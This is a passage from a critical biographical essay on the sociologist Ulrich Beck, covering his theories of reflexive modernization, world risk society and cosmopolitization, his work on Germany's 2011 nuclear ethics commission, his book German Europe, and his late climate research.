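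Despite these changes, Beck still called the result modern because he distinguished basic principles from basic institutions. Statehood is a principle, and the nation-state is one institution that realises it. Beck had argued in 1986 that the principle of equality was breaking up the old family. He and Lau now generalised this, arguing that the principles persist and even grow stronger, and that this breaks the institutions.

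Beck and his colleagues also made two corrections in response to the research. They had first assumed that new institutions would replace old ones, but they found mixtures of the two. The permanent full-time job, for instance, survived as the norm while other kinds of employment spread around it. They therefore gave up the thesis of a radical break. They also conceded that first modernity had never been as tidy as they had described it. Stepfamilies and children born outside marriage were common in feudal Europe. The new element, they argued, is that society and the law now recognise such families instead of pushing them to the margins. This claim is more modest than Beck's original one and, like his later argument from marriage law, easier to check.

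### Habermas and Münch

Beck and Lau report that the philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas discussed the programme at a conference and argued that a break within modernity would be radical only if modern principles destroyed themselves when applied to themselves. Habermas did not see this happening. He thought the weakening of national borders, the push towards individualization, the change in gender roles and the new view of nature could all count as institutional changes through which the principles advanced further. He proposed defining those principles more abstractly, as a self-critical attitude to tradition, egalitarian solidarity and the ability to choose one's own way of life.

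Beck and Lau answered that they agreed. But a liberal historian could describe the abolition of serfdom or votes for women in the same way, as old principles outgrowing old institutions. If second modernity means only this, the theory needs a further argument that the present change differs in kind from earlier ones.

The sociologist Richard Münch thought the division into two modernities was arbitrary and proposed three. The first joined liberal capitalism to the liberal constitutional state, the second added the welfare state and democracy, and the third faces ecological crisis and global capitalism. Beck and Lau agreed that every division into epochs is partly arbitrary, but said it should be judged by what researchers learn from it. Münch hoped that the way welfare states had overcome poverty would offer lessons for the new crises. Beck and Lau replied that those states had relied on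 insurance and bargaining within national borders, tools that now fail.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it cannot answer Münch, because the two sides disagree about whether the old tools fail. National governments did cut sulphur emissions with ordinary limit values and filters.

Münch also objected that reflexivity had accompanied modernity from the start. Beck and Lau replied that he had missed Beck's distinction between reflection and reflexivity. They argued that earlier societies could turn uncertainty back into certainty by appealing to progress, and that this no longer works so easily. The distinction is sound, but their own colleagues used "reflexivity" inconsistently. In the same volume of Soziale Welt, Manfred Moldaschl complained that the theory's proponents defined the term in different ways and had never made it precise enough for empirical work.

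### Could the programme have failed?

Beck and Lau wrote that they were deliberately exposing the theory to the risk of empirical failure. They deserve some credit for this, since they gave up the claim of a radical break when the findings contradicted it. From 2005 the centre also had a project on reflexive modernization in early modern Europe, which was a bold choice because a convincing case from the seventeenth century would have made the phenomenon look much less new.

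The theory as a whole was at less risk of being proved wrong. LMU Munich describes the first aim of the research as exposing "selected examples" of basic institutions that were changing or losing efficiency. Researchers who choose institutions because they seem to be in trouble will find problems but learn little about how common those problems are. A fairer test would have taken a random sample of institutions, including some that seemed to work well, and counted how many had changed.

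The categories also left little room for a negative result, because change, resistance and apparent stability can all fit the theory. According to Beck and Lau, institutions may respond to blurred boundaries by inventing flexible rules, which counts as a reflexive solution, or by reasserting the old ones, which counts as a "fundamentalism" of first modernity. Even an institution that keeps its old boundary can count as "both/and" if its members know that science no longer justifies it. They did not say when to expect each response. They called the outcome entirely open, adding "hopefully!" in brackets, which leaves the gap in Beck's 1994 account unfilled.

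They did name a test that could have been more conclusive, namely whether uncertainty in one field, such as medicine, caused uncertainty in others, such as family life and law. If it did, reflexive modernization would be one coherent change rather than several separate ones. In 2005 they saw hints of such links but had not established them.

### Beyond the nation-state

Beck came to think that sociologists were most attached to one either/or, the line between the inside and the outside of a nation. He called this habit methodological nationalism, a term he did not invent but from which he drew unusually radical conclusions. He also had a personal reason to care about the subject. Times Higher Education's *Ulrich Beck, 1944-2015* (2015) reports that he said living with Beck-Gernsheim, whose partly Jewish family had been scattered across Europe, forced him to live the cosmopolitan reality he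 wrote about.

The habit shows in research on people in Berlin who speak both Turkish and German, watch television from both countries and have plans and relatives in each. A sociologist who takes a single nation as the frame sees them as uprooted, badly integrated or caught between two cultures. Beck and Lau objected that these are all descriptions of a lack, and that the lack seems to exist only because the researcher expects everyone to belong to one country. The same people may benefit a good deal from belonging to two countries.

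Governments collect statistics by country, which reinforces the habit. Beck applied this argument to inequality at an LSE workshop in June 2002, in notes Helmut Anheier published below Calhoun's tribute. He argued that people tend to justify the smaller differences within a country by merit, while the much larger differences between countries go unnoticed. Even global studies usually compare about 200 national units. The criticism also applies to Beck's own early work, because his 1983 elevator metaphor described only West Germans.

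In *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society*, Beck (2012) repeated that he was not predicting the end of the nation-state. He thought nations could keep their flags, and nationalism could even grow stronger, while people's lives became entangled across borders. He called this entanglement cosmopolitization, and his most drastic example was the trade in kidneys. Transplant surgery became so successful that demand for organs far exceeded supply, and an illegal market grew up in which desperately poor people sell kidneys to seriously ill people, often on another continent. The buyer lives with part of the seller's body, though the two may never meet or feel any sympathy for each other. The case also fits reflexive modernization, because the success of transplant medicine undermined the ethics it rested on.

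Calhoun had made the sharpest criticism of cosmopolitan thinking in "The Class Consciousness of Frequent Travelers" (2002), which addressed cosmopolitan theorists in general. He argued that they mistook the outlook of people with good passports and credit cards for a universal one, and that they undervalued the national and local solidarity on which people with little money depend most. Beck's later distinction between cosmopolitanism and cosmopolitization offers a reply. He agreed that cosmopolitanism, as a moral ideal, was a project for elites, but argued that cosmopolitization happens to people without their consent, including people who are not frequent travellers, such as the kidney seller.

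That answers Calhoun as a description but is less convincing as politics, because Beck also wanted states to become more cosmopolitan, and the seller may need a strong national state more than anything else. India banned the organ trade by national law in 1994, but the illegal trade continued. This supports Beck's point about the limits of national law, though the seller still needs local police and courts to enforce the ban.

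### World risk society

Beck extended the theory of risk society in the same direction. In *World Risk Society* (1999) he distinguished damage caused by wealth, such as the hole in the ozone layer, from damage caused by poverty, such as the clearing of forests by people with no other livelihood. He added weapons of mass destruction as a further danger. Including poverty corrects the impression *Risikogesellschaft* could give that modern hazards result only from too much production.

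The attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to confirm that danger had become global, and in February 2002 Beck lectured on them at the LSE under the title "World Risk Society: The Terrorist Threat". He warned that past decisions about nuclear energy and present ones about gene technology, human genetics, nanotechnology and computer science had consequences that could be neither predicted nor controlled, but he did not analyse each technology in turn. The Czech translation of *Risk Society*, *Riziková společnost* (2011), includes the text of the lecture.

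Terrorism fits Beck's theory awkwardly, because the theory dealt with side effects and organized irresponsibility, whereas terrorists intend the harm and often claim responsibility for it. In *Living in the world risk society* (2006), Beck himself distinguished ecological and financial dangers from "intentional catastrophes" that exploit the vulnerability of civil society. The theory can still explain that vulnerability as a side effect of building airliners and skyscrapers, but it does not explain why anyone attacks them.

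He wrote more convincingly about the fear of further attacks. In *The cosmopolitan state*, Beck distinguished an attack, which happens in one place, from the threat that follows, which spreads everywhere and can depress a whole economy. He concluded that states could solve their national problems only by working across borders. After 2001 governments did share more intelligence and pursue terrorist funds together. But the United States also invaded Iraq in 2003 against the wishes of several allies. Beck and Lau classed its policy of "peace through war" as a return to either/or thinking, so the theory could accommodate both cooperation and its breakdown.

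In *Weltrisikogesellschaft* (2007, in English *World at Risk*), Beck defined a risk as a catastrophe that people expect but that has not yet happened. He argued that people can expect it only if someone makes it visible through images, models or news reports. As Beck later summarised the argument, global risks have no single location, nobody can calculate them reliably, and no payment can compensate for the worst of them. Insurance therefore loses its purpose, and governments have to act before the damage occurs. He thought people could respond with denial, apathy or transformation.

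This definition gave more weight to power, which Joas and Esser had found lacking in *Risikogesellschaft*. If a risk exists politically only once people recognise it, then much depends on who may declare something dangerous, who has to prove it and who pays. Beck called these rules "relations of definition", by analogy with Marx's relations of production, and treated them as a form of domination. They also give a reason to doubt that a global risk puts everyone in the same position, a question that Beck and Lau had left open in 2005. A government with its own climate scientists, lawyers and television stations can turn a threatened coastline into an international issue, while a poor island state facing the same threat has far fewer means of doing so.

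## Nuclear policy, climate research and posthumous work, 2010–2026

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-east Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Less than four weeks later Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed Beck to a commission on the ethics of Germany's energy supply. The appointment gave him a say in judging the safety of nuclear plants, after twenty-five years of criticising how experts did so.

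### The ethics commission

German nuclear policy had already changed direction twice. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the industry to close the country's reactors over about two decades. In 2010 Merkel's coalition gave the seventeen remaining reactors between eight and fourteen extra years each. The political scientist Miranda Schreurs (2014), who sat on the commission with Beck, writes in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* that Merkel responded to the accident by ordering the temporary shutdown of the seven oldest reactors and an eighth with technical problems. The commission then met for about two months. Its members included researchers, a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, former politicians and the head of the chemical company BASF. Neither the nuclear industry nor the environmental organisations had a seat.

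The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany's energy transition* (2011) recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within ten years and never restart the eight reactors already offline. It also recommended that a parliamentary representative check every year whether the country was on schedule.

The members agreed on this for different reasons. Engineers usually multiply the damage from an accident by its probability. By that formula, an accident that costs 100 billion euros and happens once in 10,000 years is no worse than a plant that does 10 million euros of damage every year. Some members rejected the comparison. They argued that nobody can limit the consequences of a nuclear disaster to one place or one generation, and that nobody has the right to impose them on others. Other members accepted that every source of energy carries risks and wanted to compare them. They also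 decided against nuclear power, because Germany had safer alternatives in 2011. Schreurs adds that even a tiny probability grows with the number of plants. With about 430 reactors in the world, one accident per reactor every 10,000 years means a major accident roughly every 25 years, the interval between Chernobyl and Fukushima.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from Beck. The report uses his term "world risk society", and the categorical position resembles what he had written about uninsurable reactors in *Gegengifte*. But Günther Bachmann, who was not a member, drafted the text for the whole commission, and the passages on risk do not name the members who argued for them. In an interview published by Eurozine, Beck said that on the commission he had pressed for a European and even a global perspective, which meant asking what a German withdrawal would do to other countries. He complained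 that Merkel still treated the German state as the unit that decides.

Beck deserves credit for that argument and for supporting the joint recommendation, but not for the phase-out itself. Merkel had stopped the eight reactors before the commission first met, and her party had just lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades. The final date of 2022 that parliament approved that summer was also close to the one the earlier government had negotiated.

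Beck defended the decision mainly on economic grounds. In a newspaper article of July 2011, translated as *Germany is Right to Opt Out of Nuclear Power*, he denied that Germans had panicked and argued that nuclear power would become more expensive while renewable energy became cheaper. He was right about renewables, since the price of solar panels fell by around 90 per cent over the next decade. The commission hoped that other countries would follow Germany, but Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 while still burning coal, which kills people every year through air pollution. The members who wanted to compare risks had accepted fossil fuels only on condition that Germany met its climate targets. Giving more weight to coal smoke in that comparison might have led Germany to close its coal plants first.

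### German Europe

For Beck, the euro crisis was a second case of a feared catastrophe that changed politics. From 2010 several eurozone countries, beginning with Greece, could no longer borrow at affordable rates. The other members lent them money on condition that they cut public spending. Beck argued in *Das deutsche Europa* (2012, in English *German Europe*) that these loans had made Germany the dominant power on the continent. *“German Europe” (Ulrich Beck)* (Durand, 2013) explains that Beck's title comes from Thomas Mann, who told students in Hamburg in 1953 to work for a European Germany and not a German Europe.

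Beck called the result an "accidental empire". Countries outside the euro lost influence over the most important decisions, and debtor countries inside it came to depend on creditors. Germany had the largest economy, so its consent mattered most. In a 2013 interview with Brown and Gilson, he dismissed talk of a "Fourth Reich" because there was neither a master plan nor an army. He also described the crisis as a redistribution of risk from banks to states, and from states to the poor, the unemployed and the elderly. The rescue money also saved the German and French banks that had lent to Greece, though Germans spoke of bankrupt Greeks.

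The book's best-known idea is "Merkiavelli", a blend of Merkel and Machiavelli, which Beck also set out in *Der Spiegel* and in openDemocracy's *The power of Merkiavelli*. In his account, Merkel offered credit on German terms, siding neither with politicians who wanted a more united Europe nor with those who wanted to refuse all help. She judged every rescue measure by whether German voters would accept it, and she prescribed to the rest of Europe the thrift that Germans admired at home. Above all, she hesitated. This put great pressure on indebted governments, because one that must repay its bonds on Friday, and does not know on Wednesday whether Berlin will agree to a loan, will accept almost any conditions.

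Beck also feared for democracy, because when a collapse seems imminent, governments can present illegal measures as the only responsible choice. He proposed a European "social contract" that would protect people as Europe had protected banks, and would make credit depend on a country's willingness to share budgets and move towards political union rather than on spending cuts. With the politician Daniel Cohn-Bendit, he also launched a manifesto for a voluntary year abroad, open to workers, pensioners and the unemployed as well as students. The manifesto extended his 1990s idea of citizen work across borders.

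The sociologist William Outhwaite (2013), in *Book Review*, agreed with much of Beck's diagnosis but doubted that austerity was specifically German or that Merkel had a strategy. He preferred the phrase "reluctant hegemon" and suggested that other governments were content to go along and let Germany take the blame. *German Europe by Ulrich Beck, translated by Rodney Livingstone*, a review in Times Higher Education, found the programme for reform unpersuasive because it relied on angry Greeks, worried Germans, senior officials and even bankers all coming to agree.

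Outhwaite's objection is strong against Beck's portrait of Merkel. Beck himself wrote that German dominance began without a plan, and said only that "we may suspect" conscious planning later. His account of the pressure on debtor countries has held up better. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected their lenders' terms in a referendum, and within days their government accepted similar ones because it would otherwise probably have had to leave the euro. But in 2020, during the pandemic, Merkel took a step towards Beck's social contract, though he had cast her as its main obstacle. She agreed to let the European Union borrow 750 billion euros jointly and give out much of it as grants.

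### The climate project

In 2012 the European Research Council (ERC) approved an Advanced Grant for Beck, which funded the largest project he had led since the Munich research centre closed. His application, printed as *Methodological Cosmopolitanism* (2013), begins with people who will never meet, such as Americans with electric toothbrushes and flood victims in Bangladesh. Climate change connects them because some help cause the harm that others suffer, but social scientists who collect data country by country do not see them as a group. Beck wanted to develop research that starts from such connections and chose climate change as the "laboratory" for testing it.

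In the first of three case studies, on world cities, Anders Blok, a sociologist in Copenhagen, was to examine climate policy in cities such as Copenhagen, Rotterdam, Beijing and Seoul, and how their planners worked together. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Greening Cosmopolitan Urbanism* (2013), he hypothesised that large cities are in some ways more important than nation-states for developing and spreading ambitious climate policies. The second concerned networks of scientists, companies and campaigners who develop low-carbon technology. Beck wanted to know how to recognise a "cosmopolitan" form of innovation and how it coexists with competition between countries. In the third, the team would study how mass media portray climate risks, and under what conditions people in different countries come to see a risk as shared.

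That last question addressed an old gap in Beck's theory, which did not specify when people respond to danger with reform rather than denial or apathy. Comparing countries could have identified some of the conditions for each response.

Beck compared Europe with East Asia because he did not want to treat European history as the model for everyone else. China and South Korea had industrialised within a few decades, so people there faced the dangers of industry while many were still waiting for its benefits. The core team in Munich was Beck, Blok, Sabine Selchow, Joy Yueyue Zhang and two doctoral students. Seven visiting fellows would join them, among them Sang-Jin Han from Seoul, Munenori Suzuki from Tokyo and Yunxiang Yan, who studied individualization in China.

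The plan shared a weakness with the earlier research centre. Beck wrote that he wanted to "validate" methodological cosmopolitanism, which is different from testing whether it works better than the alternative. Cities that join international climate networks are also the most likely to fit Blok's hypothesis. To test it properly, the team would have needed to include cities that had not joined and to measure how much each city's policy depended on national laws and money.

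Beck did not live to finish the project. He died on 1 January 2015 after a heart attack, aged 70, as DW's *Sociologist Ulrich Beck dead* (2015) reported. The ERC had awarded about €2.5 million for 2013 to 2017, but CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a contribution of only €1,047,264 and gives no reason for the difference. Most likely, the project ended early because of his death and the university received money only for the work done until then. LMU Munich lists Beck as principal investigator for only 2013 and 2014, two of the five planned years, and the smaller sum is 42 per cent of the larger.

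His colleagues nevertheless completed parts of it. The bibliography in LMU Munich's *Ulrich Beck ERC Advanced Grant ‘Methodological Cosmopolitanism’* lists Blok and Robin Tschötschel's 2016 comparison of climate policy in European and East Asian port cities. David Tyfield wrote on low-carbon innovation in China. Beck was a posthumous co-author of a 2015 article in *Nature Climate Change* on the social and economic data that climate research needs. The journal *Theory, Culture & Society* published a group of articles on his influence in Asia. By contrast, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* contains no results from the three case studies and mainly restates the ideas Beck was working on when he died.

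### Emancipatory catastrophism

Beck presented the most important of these ideas in *Emancipatory catastrophism* (2015), an article that appeared online two weeks before his death. After almost thirty years of writing about the harmful side effects of useful things, such as fertilizer and electricity, he turned to the useful side effects of harmful ones. He argued that when people expect a global catastrophe, they begin to recognise common interests and duties, which can lead to new laws, technologies and forms of cooperation.

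In Beck's account, the prospect of catastrophe violates something people hold sacred, such as the survival of their children. This produces an "anthropological shock", an experience that permanently changes how many people see the world. A "social catharsis" may follow, in which they connect problems they had treated as separate.

Beck's example was Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Black residents suffered disproportionately. Americans had long discussed racism and flood protection as separate subjects, and even researchers who studied the unequal effects of pollution had paid little attention to floods. After Katrina they began to treat floods as a question of justice, and this approach spread to countries such as South Africa and Taiwan. Beck stressed that this change also required activists, scholars and artists to explain who the victims were, who was responsible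 and what others owed them.

The example of Hurricane Katrina supports less than Beck wanted. His thesis concerns the anticipation of catastrophe, but Katrina had already happened. His evidence is also mostly academic literature, so it shows that researchers changed their minds but reveals little about voters or governments. Because the outcome depends on activists, the old objection that Beck neglected unequal power also applies here.

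The journal published several replies alongside the article, the sharpest of them by Shinichiro Asayama. In *Catastrophism toward ‘opening up’ or ‘closing down’*, Asayama (2014) contrasted an "apocalyptic" catastrophism with Beck's emancipatory one. Frightening pictures of the future climate can also create support for geoengineering, which is large-scale technical intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A government that thinks disaster is close may prefer this to years of argument over energy, consumption and justice. Fear can therefore narrow political debate as well as open it, and Beck's three steps do not determine which will happen.

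Daniel Levy, who had worked with Beck since the time of the Munich centre, proposed in *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism* (2016) changing "emancipatory" to "cosmopolitan" in the concept's name. This is an improvement, because a shared danger can connect people across borders without making any of them freer. Later events fit the more cautious wording. Almost every country joined the Paris climate agreement of December 2015, but the United States announced its withdrawal in 2017 and, after rejoining, again in 2025.

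### The Metamorphosis of the World

Beck left his last book unfinished, and Beck-Gernsheim completed it with the help of colleagues. Polity published it in English in 2016 as *The Metamorphosis of the World*, and Suhrkamp published the German edition a year later.

In the book Beck distinguishes metamorphosis from social change. In social change, some things alter while the basic assumptions stay the same, as when a coastal town builds a higher sea wall after a storm. Metamorphosis alters the assumptions themselves. The town's residents may start to ask what they can demand from people who burn coal on another continent, a question that would have made little sense to their grandparents. Beck compares people today to a caterpillar in its cocoon, turning into a butterfly without knowing it. He also distinguishes metamorphosis from revolution, because it is an unplanned side effect of what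 people do every day.

Beck wanted researchers to ask what climate change was already doing to society, as well as what society could do about it. According to BSLS's *Ulrich Beck, The Metamorphosis of the World*, this brings optimism to the subject, and Beck even wrote that climate change might save the world, though he did not predict that it would.

In *How Climate Change Might Save the World*, published in Harvard Design Magazine, Beck called class "too soft a category" for the inequalities of a warming world, since classes divide goods such as income and education while climate change distributes harm. He expected height above sea level to become a more important dividing line than class or nationality. But wealth and nationality still determine much of what a rising sea does to people. Much of Rotterdam, one of the cities in his project, lies below sea level, yet its residents are fairly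 safe because a rich state maintains the dykes. People at the same height in Bangladesh are in far greater danger.

The larger problem is that Beck's theory of metamorphosis is as hard to refute as reflexive modernization was. He wrote that metamorphosis often goes unnoticed, and that industries which resist it push it forward through the side effects they cause. Both claims may be true in particular cases, but together they leave it unclear how anyone could show that a metamorphosis is not taking place.

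The book also deals with digital surveillance. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much telephone and internet data the National Security Agency was collecting. Beck called the danger a "digital freedom risk". Unlike a reactor accident, one of his earlier examples, complete surveillance would not make people aware of the risk, because a state or company that controlled all information could also conceal that it did so. People do not feel the loss of freedom as they feel an illness or a flood, and they contribute to it when they use convenient services. The public learned of the problem only because Snowden broke the rules. Beck wanted states to recognise data protection as a global human right.

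This is one of the more original parts of his late work, and it also limits emancipatory catastrophism, because people who never feel the catastrophe may never experience the shock that is supposed to change them. Snowden's disclosures did have consequences. The European Court of Justice struck down a data-transfer agreement with the United States in 2015, and the European Union adopted a stricter data protection law in 2016. But these changes came mostly from lawyers, courts and officials, and most people went on using the same services.

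### Honours and later reception

Beck received eight honorary doctorates, the first from Jyväskylä in Finland in 1996 and the last two from Sofia and Buenos Aires in 2013. The German Sociological Association awarded him its prize in 2004. Beck, who had called his best-known book a "projective" theory, received a lifetime achievement award in 2014 from the International Sociological Association's research committee on futures research.

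German sociologists now read him much less. In their September 2026 anniversary essay in Soziopolis, Braun and Kluzik recall that for two decades after 1986 much of the discipline could hardly avoid his theses. *Risikogesellschaft* has since disappeared from most sociology curricula, and they doubt that even sociologists know what it says. They suggest that the Beck school's growing silence may be one reason. His former colleagues still use his ideas but no longer share a recognisable programme. Beck-Gernsheim died in October 2025 after a long illness, shortly after the German Sociological Association had honoured her life's work.

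Yet Braun and Kluzik were surprised by how topical the book seemed when they reopened it. They point out that, besides its better-known themes, it discusses working from home and an unconditional basic income. A few environmental sociologists still build on Beck. Ingolfur Blühdorn borrowed the subtitle of *Risikogesellschaft* for his own *Unhaltbarkeit* ("Unsustainability") in 2024, and Andreas Folkers shifts attention from the risks of modern industry to its residues in *Fossile Moderne* (2026).
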